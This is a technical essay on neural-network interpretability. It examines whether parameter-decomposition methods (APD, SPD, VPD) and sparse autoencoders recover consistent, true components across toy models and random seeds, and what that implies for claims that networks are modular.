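Evidence that does not depend on the criteria also supports the columns. The task's designers gave it five features that occur independently, and the columns match those features one to one. The pentagon is visible in W before any decomposition, so training clearly gave each feature its own direction. The argument that one column is enough also depends on what the network learned. If W were filled with random numbers, the interference between columns would often be too large for the bias to cancel, and removing the idle columns would change the output.

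This makes the recovery of the columns partly independent evidence. It is only partly independent because a task fixes a network's inputs and correct outputs, but not how the network computes one from the other. In the network with 100 functions, APD's split of the output matrix into roughly one piece per function agrees better with the task, but Bushnaq and colleagues prefer SPD's single block. They argue that SPD reproduces the original computation more cleanly and without partial second functions, and that its result fits the predictions of a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers gave them after seeing both results.

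The toy model of superposition is also an easy case for uniqueness, because its features occur independently. With 5 features, the column split uses an average of 0.25 pieces per input. If one of the pieces also read a second feature, the average would rise to almost 0.30, so minimality clearly favours keeping the features apart. The ties described earlier came from a rare feature that never appears without a common one, and from inputs that outnumber the dimensions they share. The first situation does not occur here, and the second occurs only in the identity matrix, where any pair of directions that adds up to the matrix counts as correct. The experiment therefore did not require SPD to find a particular division of that matrix.

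### What does the compressed-computation network compute?

Researchers also disagree about the ground truth for the network with 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that the network's success does not come from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, was also a core contributor to the APD paper.

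Their argument concerns the random directions that represent the features. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, and their cosine similarity is typically about 0.03 in size. Each output therefore receives about 3 per cent of every other active input, with a positive or negative sign. The correct outputs contain no such leakage, so training also pushes the neurons to cancel it. What the neurons have to supply is

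```
ReLU(x)  +  M x
```

where M is the leakage with its sign reversed. Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms. The network's advantage over representing only 50 functions grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed M. The directions that the neurons had learned lay mostly among the 50 that belong to M's largest eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches its own special directions. A network constructed from M alone, without training, had a similar pattern of errors, though it did not match the trained one. They conclude that the network is not a suitable toy model of computation in superposition.

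Braun and colleagues had suspected that the network might depend less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would. They could not settle the matter, so they used a separate name, "compressed computation".

The 100 input pieces that SPD found are still a correct division of the weights, but they are weaker evidence about the computation than they seemed. A hundred random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are linearly independent, so a split with one piece per feature exists for practically any input matrix, whatever the neurons do next, as with the lookup tables described earlier. The number of pieces does show that all 100 features affect the output in some way, because 50 pieces would have been enough if the network had ignored half of them.

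The purpose of each piece is much less certain. Both papers describe each one as helping to compute x + ReLU(x) for its own feature. If the neurons use much of their capacity to cancel leakage, a piece also helps compute the outputs of other features. The comparison with the original network could not have revealed this, because it measures only how a neuron carries a feature to that feature's own output, and leakage runs from one feature to another's output.

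The dispute also weakens the case for SPD's version of the output matrix, because a theory of computation in superposition supports that version only if this network computes in superposition. The two-layer and three-layer networks use the same kind of random directions, so the same doubt may apply to them.

### What would a better test need?

A stronger test would take its ground truth from the network's construction rather than from the decomposition criteria. Braun and colleagues did this once, with the hand-built network on which APD was only approximately right. Its inputs are a number between 0 and 5 and four switches, each on 5 per cent of the time. Each switch turns on one function, a sum of a cosine and a sine with random coefficients. A separate set of ten neurons, typically spread over both layers, approximates each function.

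APD was given exactly four components, so the experiment could not show whether it would have found that number itself. Each component captured mostly one function, but some contained weights that the original network does not have, and two were missing weights in one layer that ended up in other components. This network allowed the best independent check, and APD did worse on it than on the trained networks whose ground truth is less certain. The SPD paper does not test this network.

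If hand-written weights are part of the problem, a researcher could train several small networks separately and combine their weights in a larger one. The weights would then come from training, but the boundaries between the mechanisms would still be known.

The test should also contain a rival decomposition that scores as well as the true one, so that the result tests the criteria as well as the optimiser. If the true decomposition has the best score, recovering it tests only the optimiser. The ping-pong construction would work, because its 64 small circuits and the eight merged pieces tie on both rank and L0. If a method returned the merged pieces as readily as the circuits, the problem would be in the criteria, and better training would not fix it. VPD's frequency penalty breaks this tie, but it was designed for this kind of case, so a fair test of VPD would need a rival that the penalty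 was not designed to exclude.

However, knowing how someone built a network is not always enough to judge whether a method has found the right pieces. One person could build the two-by-two identity matrix from the split based on x1 and x2, and another could use the split based on x1 and x3. Their networks would have the same weights, so no method could tell which pieces either person had used, and failing to do so would not be an error. The mechanisms in a test must therefore make some detectable difference to the finished network. In the hand-built network, separate sets of neurons show which weights belong to which function, but they do not determine whether the ten neurons behind a function count as one mechanism or several.

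## Whether repeated runs find the same components

The right answer is at least roughly known for toy models, but nobody knows which mechanisms a language model uses. Researchers can still rerun a decomposition with a different random seed and compare the results. The seed sets the starting values of the components and the random draws during training. If the objective has one best decomposition for a given network and dataset, and training finds it, every seed should lead to the same components.

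In an appendix to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report decomposing their 67-million-parameter model five times, with the settings of the main decomposition and a different seed each time. They compared the runs by MMCS, this time matching each object in one run to its nearest counterpart in another. They did the same for transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 entries, using five seeds for each kind.

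| What the score compares | MMCS between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
| Untrained VPD, write vectors | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, read vectors | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, rank-one pieces | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Multi-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
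| Single-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Multi-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

The untrained vectors score above zero because MMCS takes the highest similarity among many candidates. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, but the closest of a thousand random directions to a given one has a similarity of about 0.12. Trained runs match much more closely than that, but a similarity of 0.28 is still an angle of about 74 degrees, so the average subcomponent has no close copy in another run.

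### Consistency depends on the objective

Changing the training target from the model's final output to each layer's activations raises the single-layer transcoder's score from 0.44 to 0.81. A layer's activations are 768 numbers at every token position, and the transcoder has to match all of them. When the target is the final output, the transcoder can produce different activations as long as the later layers turn them into the same prediction, so more solutions are acceptable.

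VPD also trains on the final output, and its vectors recur across runs slightly more consistently than those of transcoders trained on the same target. This may be partly because VPD trained for longer, on about 13 billion tokens judging by its settings, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not make VPD match every layer's activations because those activations include noise from superposition, which does not affect the model's performance. A decomposition that reproduced the activations perfectly would also describe that noise. They trained one decomposition with an added penalty on errors in the activations, but this reduced the errors only from 0.41 to 0.33, so ordinary VPD already reproduces the activations almost as well. Repeating that run with several seeds would show whether the penalty also makes VPD more consistent.

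Every run in such an experiment has the same objective, so even perfect agreement between runs would show only that the network, the data and the objective together determine the components. Another reasonable objective might still lead to different ones.

### What the average hides

A score of 0.28 could mean that another run recovers every subcomponent with equal distortion, or that it recovers some exactly and others not at all. The other scores help narrow down the possibilities, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of their write vectors multiplied by the similarity of their read vectors.

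| Case | Write vectors | Read vectors | Rank-one pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent repeats equally well | 0.48 | 0.52 | at most 0.25 |
| 27% repeat exactly, the rest only by chance | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Measured | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The measurements imply that some subcomponents repeat better than others, but that many of those without an exact copy still resemble something in the other run. A plot of the individual similarities would show how large each group is.

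This inference assumes that the vector scores ignore sign. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves a subcomponent unchanged, so a score that treated flipped vectors as opposites would miss some exact copies. Scores for whole rank-one subcomponents avoid this problem because the two flips cancel, so 0.28 is the safest of VPD's figures.

MMCS also gives every subcomponent equal weight, regardless of how often the network uses it. The network uses only about 2 per cent of the alive subcomponents at a given token position, so the score mostly reflects rarely used subcomponents. Weighting each subcomponent by how often it is used would show how much of the explanation of a typical token repeats between runs.

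### How exact decompositions can differ

Two runs can have low similarity even if neither is wrong. For example, one run might split the two-by-two identity matrix along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another along axes turned by 45 degrees. Both splits are exact and their vectors span the same plane, but each vector has a similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other split. For the rank-one pieces, the similarity is the square of this, or 0.5.

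The tied solutions in the earlier examples also have low scores:

| Two exact splits of the identity matrix | Write vectors | Read vectors | Rank-one pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular axes, 45 degrees apart | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Three inputs: the split based on x1 and x2, and the one based on x1 and x3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Continuous tie: c = 0 and c = 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The scores can fall further in more dimensions. For an identity matrix in 15 dimensions, two randomly rotated sets of perpendicular axes would score a little over 0.5 for their vectors and about 0.3 for their rank-one pieces. VPD's scores are close to these, so rotations within blocks of moderate size would be enough to produce them, but this does not show that VPD's runs differ by rotations.

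Grouping should undo such differences. If the runs differed only in this way and the grouping step put each block back together, the grouped components would score close to 1. They score 0.32, barely more than the ungrouped pieces, so either the runs differ in ways that grouping cannot repair or the grouping step does not find the right blocks. The second explanation remains possible because the grouping step's main setting, α, received little tuning.

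Some differences may not affect the network at all. Suppose the read vectors of two matching subcomponents have one part in common, and each has a second part of the same length in a direction where the activations are always zero. If the second parts are perpendicular to each other, the read vectors have a similarity of 0.5 but give identical results on every input. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a milder form of this is plausible. Bushnaq and colleagues compare attention heads using a similarity measure that weights directions by how much the activations vary. Applying the same weighting to the seed runs would show how much of their disagreement lies in directions where the activations hardly vary.

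### How to find the cause of a disagreement

A low score can mean that the runs found different but equally good optima, that they divided the same subspace differently, or that training was incomplete. More than one of these can be true at once. Merging pieces can remove differences in how the subspace was divided, while better training can fix a failure to converge.

*PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations and finds a mean similarity of about 0.35 between seeds. The seeds may have found "different but equally valid decompositions", as *PhysSAE* concludes, but low similarity alone cannot establish this, because two poor decompositions can be just as dissimilar.

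The first step is to compare the runs' losses, which can reveal a run that stopped too early. For VPD, each loss term must be compared separately, because the penalty on the remainder dominates the total and could hide a difference in the other terms. The VPD paper lists final losses only for the main run. If the losses are equal, training longer would help distinguish true optima from stalled runs, especially if the runs kept becoming more similar.

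Subspace overlap can detect different cuts. For a read vector v from one run, let v' be the nearest vector that can be made by combining the read vectors of the other run. The overlap is

```
overlap  =  (length of v')^2 / (length of v)^2
```

The overlap is 1 for both pairs of axes in the plane, although their vectors score only 0.71. The test has to use small groups of vectors, because vectors that span the whole space have an overlap of 1 with anything. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, VPD kept 15 alive subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. Fifteen vectors span at most 15 of 768 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.02 for the query matrix, compared with about 0.29 for the value matrix. The query and key matrices are therefore good places to test whether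 different seeds find the same subspace.

A researcher could also match subcomponents by their pattern of use, which comparing vectors or subspaces does not reveal. This would mean recording the causal importance of every subcomponent on the same text and pairing those that are important at the same positions. In the continuous tie, the common piece and the rare piece keep their patterns of use for every value of c, so this method pairs them perfectly even though their vectors differ. In the three-input example, the patterns change between solutions. In the solution based on x1 and x2, one piece is needed on x1 and x3, and the other on x2 and x3. In the solution based on x1 and x3, one piece is needed on x1 and x2, and the other on x2 and x3. Only one pattern appears in both solutions, so describing the components by when the network needs them would give two different accounts.

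Subcomponents that are perfectly paired by use may still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a further check for sparse autoencoders, which compares the effects of edits on the network's output. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass this test alongside how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed rose between layers 6 and 11. The same check would suit VPD, because a researcher can remove its subcomponents from the real weights.

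### Matching components across sizes

The low similarity between VPD runs also weakens the evidence against splitting that Bushnaq and colleagues draw from their cross-size matching test. In that test, 57.0 per cent of the entries in the smaller single-layer transcoder had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD.

Two write vectors count as a match in this comparison if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. But the best match between two VPD runs of the same size averages only 0.48, and there is no reason to expect runs of different sizes to agree better. Many subcomponents would therefore have no match, let alone two, whether or not the larger run had split them. Single-layer transcoders average 0.81 between seeds, so most of their entries should have at least one match.

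Interpreting the 2.7 per cent requires knowing what share of subcomponents had any match. If only one in ten did, more than a quarter of those had several matches, whereas if half did, about one in twenty had several. Without that share, the result is weak evidence that VPD's components do not split between runs.

The paper reports qualitatively the same pattern for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower thresholds are more informative, because a typical VPD match exceeds 0.3 while a chance match usually does not. A low rate of multiple matches at those thresholds would be harder to attribute to differences between seeds. Comparing only write vectors is a further limitation, since two subcomponents can write in the same direction but read different things. The nearly constant number of alive subcomponents in the capacity experiment is better evidence against splitting, since it does not depend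 on matching.

The transcoder results also show that entries can repeat well across seeds without being unique. In the kind of transcoder that scored 0.81, more than half of the entries had several matches in a larger dictionary. Its entries are fairly reproducible at a given dictionary size, but they depend partly on that size.

### What sparse autoencoders show about seeds

There is much more evidence about how seeds affect sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations instead of weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only their starting weights. Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders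 one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them on Pythia 160M, a small language model. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

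No directly comparable figure exists for VPD, but its average similarity of 0.28 sets an upper limit. If a subcomponent's read and write vectors both have a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner, the rank-one pieces have a similarity of at least 0.49. At most 58 per cent of the subcomponents can therefore meet that standard. The true share is probably well below that, because reaching 58 per cent would require all the others to have a similarity of zero.

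Paulo and Belrose found almost the same shared fraction when they paired features one-to-one as when they simply took the nearest feature, so the pairing method has little effect on the measured agreement here. The design and training of the autoencoders mattered more. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher in autoencoders that penalise the total activation of their features than in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

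Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that do not reappear across runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its decoder similarity to a feature in that run was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent in almost none.

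The unstable features mattered less to the network. They activated on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. If rare VPD subcomponents also vary most between seeds, weighting the average by use would raise it above 0.28. However, rarer features may not always be less stable, because Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched features that activated more often than many shared ones.

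Although the unstable features changed from run to run, they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the autoencoders often divide a shared region of activation space in different ways. Some of the overlap would occur by chance, because the region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of a random vector's squared length on average.

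Their synthetic experiment supports the explanation more directly. They built a 32-dimensional dataset from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs recovered the plane better than the individual features in it. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in a language model.

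With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Insufficient training is therefore unlikely to fully explain the instability in these autoencoders, although a method can stop improving without reaching its best solution. VPD's objective is different enough that it would need a similar experiment.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic tests still rated many of the features as interpretable. The VPD experiment lacks this control. Its baseline uses untrained components for a trained network, so it shows that training the components makes them agree, but not why. If VPD's runs agreed as well on a network with random weights, the agreement could not come from what the network had learned.

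### Ways to make runs agree

Some methods make autoencoders more consistent but often make them worse in other ways. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, an autoencoder that penalises total activation had 81 per cent stable features, compared with 52 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with a similar number of active features. But it explained 83.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2 per cent for TopK. Another design, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, explained 88.4 per cent of the variance and had 62 per cent stable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the autoencoder's weights.

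Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by pooling features from many runs. They removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Some of its features drifted towards less stable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

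Applying the same idea to VPD would be harder because the components have to add up to the weights, and subcomponents picked from several runs generally would not. A researcher could keep the subcomponents that recur, subtract them from the weights and train new ones on the difference. If the losses ended up as low as before, the recurring subcomponents could all be part of one good decomposition, and the seed would affect only the rest.

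*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument for seeking consistency. It recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and shows that TopK autoencoders on language-model activations can reach an average similarity of about 0.80 with one-to-one matching. This is compatible with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, because poor matches still add to an average but are left out of their stricter count. The models and dictionary sizes also differ.

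Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to explain when repeated runs of a TopK autoencoder should find the same features. The autoencoder must reconstruct the data almost perfectly with a fixed number of features, its encoder must recover the right features from their sum, and the data must contain enough combinations of features. Nobody can verify the last condition on real activations, so they treat high consistency between runs on such data as empirical evidence of uniqueness, not proof.

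On synthetic data that met these assumptions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true features with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for autoencoders that penalise total activation. On language models, TopK autoencoders were the less consistent of the two designs in both of the other studies. The synthetic data had a fixed number of active features, as TopK assumes, but real activations may not. The design that is more consistent on a real model may therefore not be the one that better recovers the true features.

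Their other synthetic experiments show that runs can disagree even when each is nearly right. Autoencoders with 160 features available to learn 80 true ones matched the truth with a similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, which lets several learned features compete to represent the same true one. The scoring may also contribute, because the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 pairs, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160, including any surplus features that match nothing. Surplus features are a less natural explanation for VPD's low scores, because VPD leaves most of its spare subcomponents unused.

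### Should inconsistency count against a decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much their seed results matter. They consider consistency desirable, other things being equal, but think mechanistic faithfulness is probably closer to what a decomposition should achieve. Neural networks learn well partly because many different settings of their weights solve the same task. They think there might likewise be a whole space of optimal ways to decompose a network, all of them mechanistically faithful.

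That analogy needs an extra step, because a task can have many possible networks without each network having many decompositions, and the seed experiment keeps the network's weights fixed. The missing step could be that some parts of the weights hardly affect the output, so a decomposition can divide those parts among its components in many ways. The ties described earlier are a more direct argument, because in those cases one fixed matrix has several optimal decompositions. Neither argument shows that the five VPD runs are equally good. VPD's ablation test also becomes much harder to pass as the adversary takes more steps, so all five runs might fall short of mechanistic faithfulness.

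Song and colleagues agree that consistency cannot replace faithfulness, since a method can repeatedly produce the same misleading explanation, but they object to treating inconsistency as harmless. If someone studies, removes or amplifies a feature that exists in only one run, the findings may be an artefact of the seed. Paulo and Belrose accept a weaker role for the features and describe them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses.

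Differences between runs matter more for some claims than for others. In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the opening characters of emoticons, such as a colon. They changed one subcomponent's write vector so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked on the model's actual weights, and that result stands even if a run with another seed finds different subcomponents. But a claim that this matrix has six separate emoticon mechanisms depends on how VPD divided it, and a second run might find four or nine.

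Repeating the analysis on all five seed runs would test such claims directly. Someone could look for emoticon subcomponents in each run, make the same kind of edit, and compare the changes in the model's predictions and the side effects. The findings might repeat even if the vectors differ between runs. In *PhysSAE*, a measure of how localised the causal effects are stayed stable across separately trained networks, although the dictionary entries changed with the autoencoder's seed.

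## What differing decompositions imply for claims of modularity

Whether it matters that runs disagree depends on what someone means by calling a network modular. The word covers at least three claims:

- Sparse use: there is some way to divide the network's weights into parts so that each input needs only a few of them.
- True parts: one particular set of parts, such as the subcomponents from a given VPD run, is the set of modules that the network has.
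- Separate change: a person can remove or alter a part and change one behaviour while leaving the others alone.

One good decomposition is enough to show that a network uses only a few of its parts on each input. A second decomposition that divides the weights differently, but uses equally few parts per input, is another example of this. The claim that a decomposition has found the network's true parts requires either that all good decompositions agree or that there is a reason to prefer one of them. The claim that parts can be changed separately concerns individual parts, so if altering a part changes only one behaviour, that result stands even if no other decomposition contains the same part.

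A network can satisfy one of these claims without the others. If it applies the two-by-two identity matrix to inputs whose two entries vary freely, it allows separate change but not sparse use. Removing the piece for the first entry changes only the first output, but practically every input needs both pieces of any split. The three inputs spaced 120 degrees apart allow sparse use, because an average of 4/3 pieces per input is enough, but three different splits achieve that average, so they do not give true parts.

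In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues base parameter decomposition on the assumption that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same extent. Otherwise, they argue, the network would have no distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and could not be decomposed into separable units. Their footnote about first having to accept that mechanisms exist outside toy models qualifies a different claim, that the components are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms.

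In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as any set of components that meets the criteria of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. But two different sets could both meet these criteria, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

Goodfire, the company where the VPD paper's core contributors work, makes a stronger claim in public. Its *Paper Summary* describes the method as a step towards explaining computation "in the model's own terms" and states that subcomponents with the right properties justify confidence in "real, computational structure". In the paper's appendix, the same researchers allow for a space of optimal decompositions. The two statements are compatible only if "real, computational structure" does not have to be a unique set of parts.

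### From disagreement to "imposed"

The argument that differing decompositions undermine modularity has five steps:

1. Repeated decompositions of the same network give different components.
2. The different decompositions are equally good.
3. Nothing else about the network favours one of them.
4. The method or the random seed therefore decided which components came out, so they are imposed.
5. The network is therefore not modular.

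The seed experiments support the starting point for VPD, although a score based on vectors can miss similarities in what the components do. Showing that the runs are equally good is much harder. In the toy network that computes 100 functions, SPD split the output matrix further under a high penalty on importance, largely because of a detail of the training code. SPD had let importances fall slightly below zero, which made some masks negative and training unstable. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that keeping the masks at zero or above removed most of the extra splitting, so the high-penalty result is poor evidence that the network has two equally good decompositions.

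In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained to compute logical functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. "Either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps.

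Méloux and colleagues searched the network's sub-networks, or circuits, and found many that compute XOR perfectly alone. For a single circuit, they found several consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

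The explanations found by Méloux and colleagues are equally good by the stated criteria, because none of them makes any errors. They also conflict, in that they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but give different algorithms or locations. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing because the explanations answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question and the kind of simplification, so this defence does not apply to their results. It could apply to two VPD groupings made with different values of α, which sets the penalty on rank, but not to two runs that differ only in their seeds.

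Some ties disappear under a stricter test. The circuit search requires only that a sub-network give the right outputs on its own, whereas VPD's ablation test also requires that restoring any of the omitted parts does no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents their language model uses to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". When they scaled every subcomponent by its importance, 14 were enough to predict the bracket, but the prediction failed completely when an adversary chose the masks. When they used adversarial masks in the search, a closely related prediction on the same text required 162 subcomponents.

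The weaker test would therefore have accepted a small circuit that leaves out most of the computation. But a strict test does not guarantee a unique decomposition, since the three best splits of the plane all pass the ablation test without error.

When two decompositions tie, further evidence may favour one. In the continuous tie described earlier, the common piece can take over any amount c of what the rare piece reads, because the rare entry is never active alone. Adding even a few inputs with only the rare entry active breaks the tie, because these inputs need one piece when c is 0 and two otherwise. The split that keeps the entries apart is then the best one. The weights have not changed, so the tie came from the limited range of the data. The three inputs in the plane have no comparable tie-breaker, as long as the criterion treats all three alike.

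### What equally good decompositions share

Suppose that a real tie remains and that the seed decides which decomposition comes out. It still does not follow that everything about the decomposition comes from the seed. The three best splits of the plane agree on some statements and disagree on others:

| Statement | True in how many of the three splits |
|---|---|
| The average input needs 4/3 pieces | 3 |
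| Exactly one input needs both pieces | 3 |
| Each piece matters on two of the three inputs | 3 |
| Inputs x1 and x3 have a piece in common | 2 |
| Input x3 needs both pieces | 1 |

A statement that holds in every best split depends only on the network, the data and the criteria, not on the seed. Every best split has one input that needs both pieces, but that input is x3 in only one of the splits.

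Researchers could make a similar list for a language model. In the main VPD run, the second layer uses 19 subcomponents per position and the fourth uses 92. If all five seed runs gave similar numbers, the difference between the layers would be a finding about the model under VPD's criteria, even if few individual subcomponents recurred. The runs could also match in the subspace that a matrix's subcomponents read from, and in the combined effect of removing every subcomponent that responds to emoticons.

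Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network. For example, every VPD run produces rank-one pieces because the method allows no others. To separate the network's contribution from the method's, researchers have to keep the method fixed and change the network.

Researchers can still learn something about a network from a criterion they chose, if some networks cannot meet it. An identity matrix in d dimensions, with inputs that vary freely in all d directions, needs at least d rank-one pieces for practically every input, so no choice of penalty can make its decomposition sparse without causing errors. If another network has an accurate sparse decomposition, that is partly a fact about the network. VPD also leaves less room for invented structure than a transcoder does, because every combination of its components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

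Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, treat decomposability as a property that a trained classifier may or may not have. For a classifier to qualify, its combined parts must agree with it near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class. The parts must also overlap by less than a set amount, and each must be smaller than the whole network. Without the limits on overlap and size, a copy of the network would count as a perfect decomposition.

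Language models largely met the conditions, but vision models often failed, so passing the test is not automatic. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because Lee and colleagues may have missed a decomposition that exists. The limits on error, overlap and size are also choices, and different limits could change the result for borderline networks.

### Modules made of neurons, weights or subspaces

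Studies of modularity can disagree about the same network because they allow different kinds of parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) re-examines a type of recurrent network that performs many cognitive tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues had found that the neurons in some of these networks form groups that specialise in different tasks. Networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, had no such groups, so they seemed not to be modular.

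Saha and colleagues looked for modules for two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They considered three kinds of module: groups of neurons, subspaces found by rotating the activations, and subspaces found by any invertible linear map within a limit on distortion. They removed each task's module in turn and measured performance on both tasks. Their score is high only if each removal harms its own task and spares the other, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

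| Kind of module | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has modules if a module can be a subspace, but not if it must be a group of neurons. Removing a subspace has the same effect however the axes within it are mixed, so the result identifies subspaces but not particular directions inside them.

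Another approach looks for modules among individual weights. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used masks learned by gradient descent to study whether neural networks are modular. Bushnaq and colleagues compare such masks to their own importance predictors, but note that the earlier methods learn one mask for a whole set of inputs and keep or drop each weight individually. Those methods also use the mask itself as the ablation, without checking partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think the resulting sub-networks are unlikely to be mechanistically faithful.

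Allowing more kinds of parts increases the risk of finding modules in any network. Saha and colleagues tested for this in ten recurrent networks that judge the motion or the colour of a stimulus:

| Map used to define the two subspaces | Average dissociation score |
|---|---|
| Learned from the correct targets | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.001 |
| Learned from shuffled targets | 0.010 |

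They also tried pairs of tasks with overlapping computations in the earlier networks. These pairs scored at most about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings, so a flexible map alone was not enough to produce a dissociation.

This is good evidence that the networks contain separable subspaces for the tasks, but it does not show that the learned map is the only one that would work. The method also requires naming two functions in advance, and it divides activations instead of weights. VPD has no list of functions to test, so it needs a different control.

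### What would L0 be without modules?

The average of 205 subcomponents per token position is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a matrix of random numbers can also have a sparse decomposition. If a matrix has 100 inputs and only two are active at a time, splitting it by column gives an L0 of 2 and passes the ablation test exactly, whatever numbers it contains. Similarly, a language model's embedding matrix would decompose as sparsely if it were random as it does after training, because each token uses only its own vector. VPD leaves the embedding matrix out, but the text may also make the activations that enter later matrices sparse in some directions.

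L0 is also hard to interpret without the number of alive subcomponents. If a matrix has rank 10 and every input needs the same ten subcomponents, L0 is 10, which is low for a matrix with 768 dimensions, but no subcomponent is specific to any input. In VPD's main decomposition, most of the alive subcomponents are inactive at a typical position. This is closer to what people mean by modularity, but the objective rewards sparsity and may achieve some of it by reducing accuracy.

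The missing comparison is to run the same objective on networks that should not be modular, or that have no trained structure. Three kinds would be useful:

| Network to decompose | What a low L0 would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | Sparse use does not require training |
| The trained model with the entries of each matrix shuffled | The sizes of the weights matter more than their arrangement |
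| A network trained on a task that needs all its parts on every input | The objective produces sparsity where there should be none |

The trained and random networks have to be compared at equal accuracy, because any network can have a low L0 if large errors are acceptable. Varying the penalty on importance would give a curve of error against L0 for each network. Comparing single runs with identical coefficients would be misleading, because the penalty that suits the trained network may be far too strong or too weak for a random one.

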